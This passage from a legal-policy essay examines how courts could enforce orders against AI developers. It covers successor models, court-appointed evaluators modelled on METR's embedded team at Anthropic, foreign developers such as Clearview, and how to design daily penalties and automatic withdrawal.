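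The case is discouraging for anyone who wants to change an AI product. The Supreme Court will hear it more than five years after the injunction, and Gonzalez Rogers learned what Apple had done only by reading its internal documents. If a judge ordered the chatbot's developer to show a helpline banner, the developer could show it in pale grey for two seconds and report that it had complied. To discover that this was deliberate, the judge might need to see the developer's tests of how few people noticed the banner.

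### When a successor replaces the named model

An AI developer's simplest way around an order is to release its next model. If the order names only version 1 of a chatbot, the developer can obey it and still launch version 2 on schedule with the same fault.

The result could depend on how the Supreme Court decides Apple's case. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, if version 2 were only a lightly fine-tuned version 1, it would look like an attempt to defeat the order, and the judge could find the developer in contempt. Under the stricter rule, the developer could argue that the order didn't mention version 2. The man would have to return to court for a new order, and the developer might have version 3 ready by then.

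Appealing to the spirit of an order helps less when the developer acts in good faith. A developer that trains a replacement model from scratch and mistakenly believes it has fixed the fault hasn't tried to evade the order, but its users are in just as much danger. An order that covers only models derived from the old weights would also miss the replacement. The order should therefore cover the product as well as the weights, including any model that answers users through the developer's app or API.

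The court has no proof against version 2, so the order shouldn't ban it in advance. The order could require the developer to give the court 30 days' notice before replacing the model, and require the new model to pass the same re-test before it handles conversations about self-harm. That is a small burden on a developer that tests its models properly. The order would also state the forbidden conduct clearly, so it should survive whichever rule the Supreme Court chooses. The duty should end after a few years or several passed tests. Otherwise, the court would be supervising models that have little in common with the one that injured the man.

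### Who could watch

A judge can't personally check a model every month, but a federal court can appoint a special master under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 53. This is an outsider who handles part of a case and can oversee compliance after judgment. The master can recommend a contempt finding, but only the judge can make one. The master also needs a definite standard to measure compliance against. In New Mexico's case against Meta, Judge Biedscheid refused to appoint a child safety monitor because the proposed standards were vague.

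Software cases have used committees of experts to check compliance. When Microsoft settled its antitrust case with the US government in the early 2000s, the judgment created a committee of three experts who worked on site at the company and could read its source code. But it barred the members, who knew most about Microsoft's compliance, from testifying, and it kept their findings out of any enforcement hearing.

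The Ninth Circuit suggested a similar committee to help set Apple's fee, modelled on the one in Epic's separate case against Google. Epic and Google each choose one member of that committee, and those two choose the third. The man and the developer could pick experts in the same way, which would make it harder for either side to call the committee biased.

Outside evaluators have also begun to work inside an AI company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic brought in six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and gave them company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like". Anthropic wants evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does, and requires that they hold no shares in the company and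 don't depend on it financially. METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto them.

The first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concern how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Although METR was honest about these limits, readers still have to take its word for the conclusions.

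OpenAI kept tighter control over an earlier evaluation, of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. But OpenAI did give METR a version of the model without the usual safeguards and access to its unedited reasoning. According to Perez, Sam Altman committed OpenAI in September to the arrangement for embedded evaluators that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed.

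METR's team at Anthropic already has much of the access that a court's monitor would need, but it works by agreement with the company it evaluates. To serve a court, evaluators would need different terms:

- The court appoints them and defines their task, and the developer can't dismiss them or narrow their scope.
- They give the judge a complete report in private. The judge decides what to remove from the public version, after hearing from both sides.
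- They must report a breach within days, even if the developer asks for a delay.
- They keep their test data and methods, so that the developer's experts and the injured person's can repeat the tests and question the evaluators in court.

Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter for evaluators in general, as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Perez would go beyond private agreements and give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that might justify stopping a system.

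However, employees may stop talking openly to an evaluator who might testify against their employer. The public could lose more from that than the court gains from the testimony, since METR's team is looking for much larger dangers than a faulty chatbot. A court would do better to appoint separate people with similar access and leave the existing arrangements alone.

### Developers abroad

A court can't easily watch or punish a developer that has no office, staff or money in the country. It first has to decide how far its order should reach. *Google v. Equustek* (2017) began when a small Canadian technology company accused a distributor, Datalink, of selling the company's products as Datalink's own. Datalink ignored court orders, left British Columbia and kept selling online. Google removed 345 pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved its listings to new pages. The Supreme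 Court of Canada upheld an order to remove Datalink's websites from Google's results worldwide, because most of the sales were outside Canada.

Google went to a federal court in California, which held that the order conflicted with Section 230 and blocked its enforcement in the United States. A Canadian judge refused to cancel the order, since the American decision didn't mean that Google would break US law by obeying it.

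*Google v. CNIL* (2019) reached the opposite result. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for limiting its removal of search results about individuals to users in Europe. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law did not require worldwide removal. It required removal throughout the EU, with measures to prevent or seriously discourage people there from finding the results. National authorities remained free to order worldwide removal in a suitable case.

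Whether an order applies in one country or worldwide matters less for retraining, since the new version may go to everyone anyway. For withdrawals, the scope should depend mainly on whether use of the model abroad can still harm the victim. If an Italian court orders a chatbot offline in Italy, people there are mostly safe from it, even if it still runs in Brazil. But if a model can make fake nude images of an Italian woman, someone in Brazil can create them and send them to her colleagues, so she has a much better claim to a worldwide order.

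Clearview AI collected billions of photos from the internet for its facial recognition database, and refused to obey when European authorities ordered it to stop and to delete people's data. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. The French regulator, the CNIL, also gave it two months to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. In 2023 the CNIL demanded another €5.2 million because Clearview had sent no proof of compliance. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. Clearview called that decision unlawful and unenforceable, saying it had no place of business and no customers in the EU.

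In Britain, Clearview appealed against a fine of £7.5 million and an order to delete British residents' data. A tribunal sided with the company in 2023 because its customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal held that British data protection law did apply and sent the case back. That month noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, arguing that EU authorities had found no way to enforce their fines. In the United States, where a court could punish it, Clearview had accepted the limits in its settlement with the ACLU.

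American courts generally don't collect fines for foreign governments, so Clearview could ignore the European fines as long as it kept its money in the United States. Authorities can still act against people and organisations within their own borders. Sweden fined its police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands not to use it. Noyb's complaint targets Clearview's managers, who might travel to Europe. Against a foreign chatbot, a court could order the study-help company to stop using the model, or app stores to remove the app. Perez proposes emergency powers to order companies that provide the underlying infrastructure to cut off access in this way. These measures don't remove anyone's data from Clearview's database or change the chatbot for people elsewhere.

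### Penalties for disobedience

When an authority can enforce a penalty against a developer, the penalty has to cost the developer more than it earns by disobeying. The developer from the previous section has a turnover of €10 billion a year, a third of it from the chatbot that an authority has ordered offline. The table compares the revenue the developer keeps by leaving the chatbot on with two daily penalties, in millions of euros.

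| Days of disobedience | Chatbot revenue | Penalty at the AI Office's daily maximum | Penalty that starts at €50,000 and doubles every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 91 | 14 | 51 |
| 15 | 137 | 21 | 1,638 |

The flat penalty never exceeds the revenue, but the doubling penalty does on the eleventh day. This comparison overstates the developer's incentive to keep the chatbot running, because switching it off would also save computing costs. Even so, a flat penalty would have to be much higher to work.

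In 2023, an American judge penalized Twitter for delaying the handover of data under a search warrant for Donald Trump's account. The penalty started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000, which an appeals court upheld. A judge who used this method against an AI developer should set a ceiling, because the total would exceed $50 trillion after a month.

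Daily penalties suit orders that a developer can obey at once better than orders to repair a model. Engineers can't always fix a model faster when the fine goes up, and they may release an untested repair to stop the penalties.

A court can punish disobedience or press a company to comply through contempt. Civil contempt pushes the company to obey or compensates the other side, and requires "clear and convincing" evidence. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience and requires stronger proof and, for serious penalties, a jury. A judge can mistake one for the other. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had announced in advance a fixed fine for every breach of a detailed order during a miners' strike, and the total passed $64 million. The US Supreme Court held that the fines still in dispute, about $52 million, were criminal, so the union should have had a jury trial.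 A judge who fined an AI developer €100,000 for every dangerous reply might make the same mistake. Contempt can also reach individuals, as it did with Apple's officer, and managers may worry more about a criminal referral than about fines on their employer.

**Fines tied to turnover** keep a large company from treating the penalty as negligible. Under the EU AI Act, the developer could owe up to €300 million for refusing a request about its general-purpose model, which is about 33 days of the chatbot's revenue. But such fines come late. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for breaking a privacy order that the FTC had issued in 2012. Its share price rose when the news broke. For a start-up with high costs and almost no revenue, a percentage of turnover would be a very small fine.

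**Automatic withdrawal** avoids much of this. The order allows the repaired chatbot to handle conversations about self-harm only until a set date, unless the independent tester has certified a pass by then. Nobody has to prove that the developer acted in bad faith. Delay costs the developer money, so it has a reason to cooperate with the tester. The developer can end the withdrawal at any time by passing the test, which answers the Ninth Circuit's objection to the permanent ban on Apple's commissions.

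The date has to be realistic, and the judge should extend it if the tester causes the delay, or users could lose a safe chatbot because of a scheduling problem. The withdrawal also depends on someone at the company turning the feature off, so the order needs a steep daily penalty for noncompliance. A breach would be easy to prove, because a tester with an ordinary account could send the chatbot a message about self-harm the morning after that date and see whether it answers.
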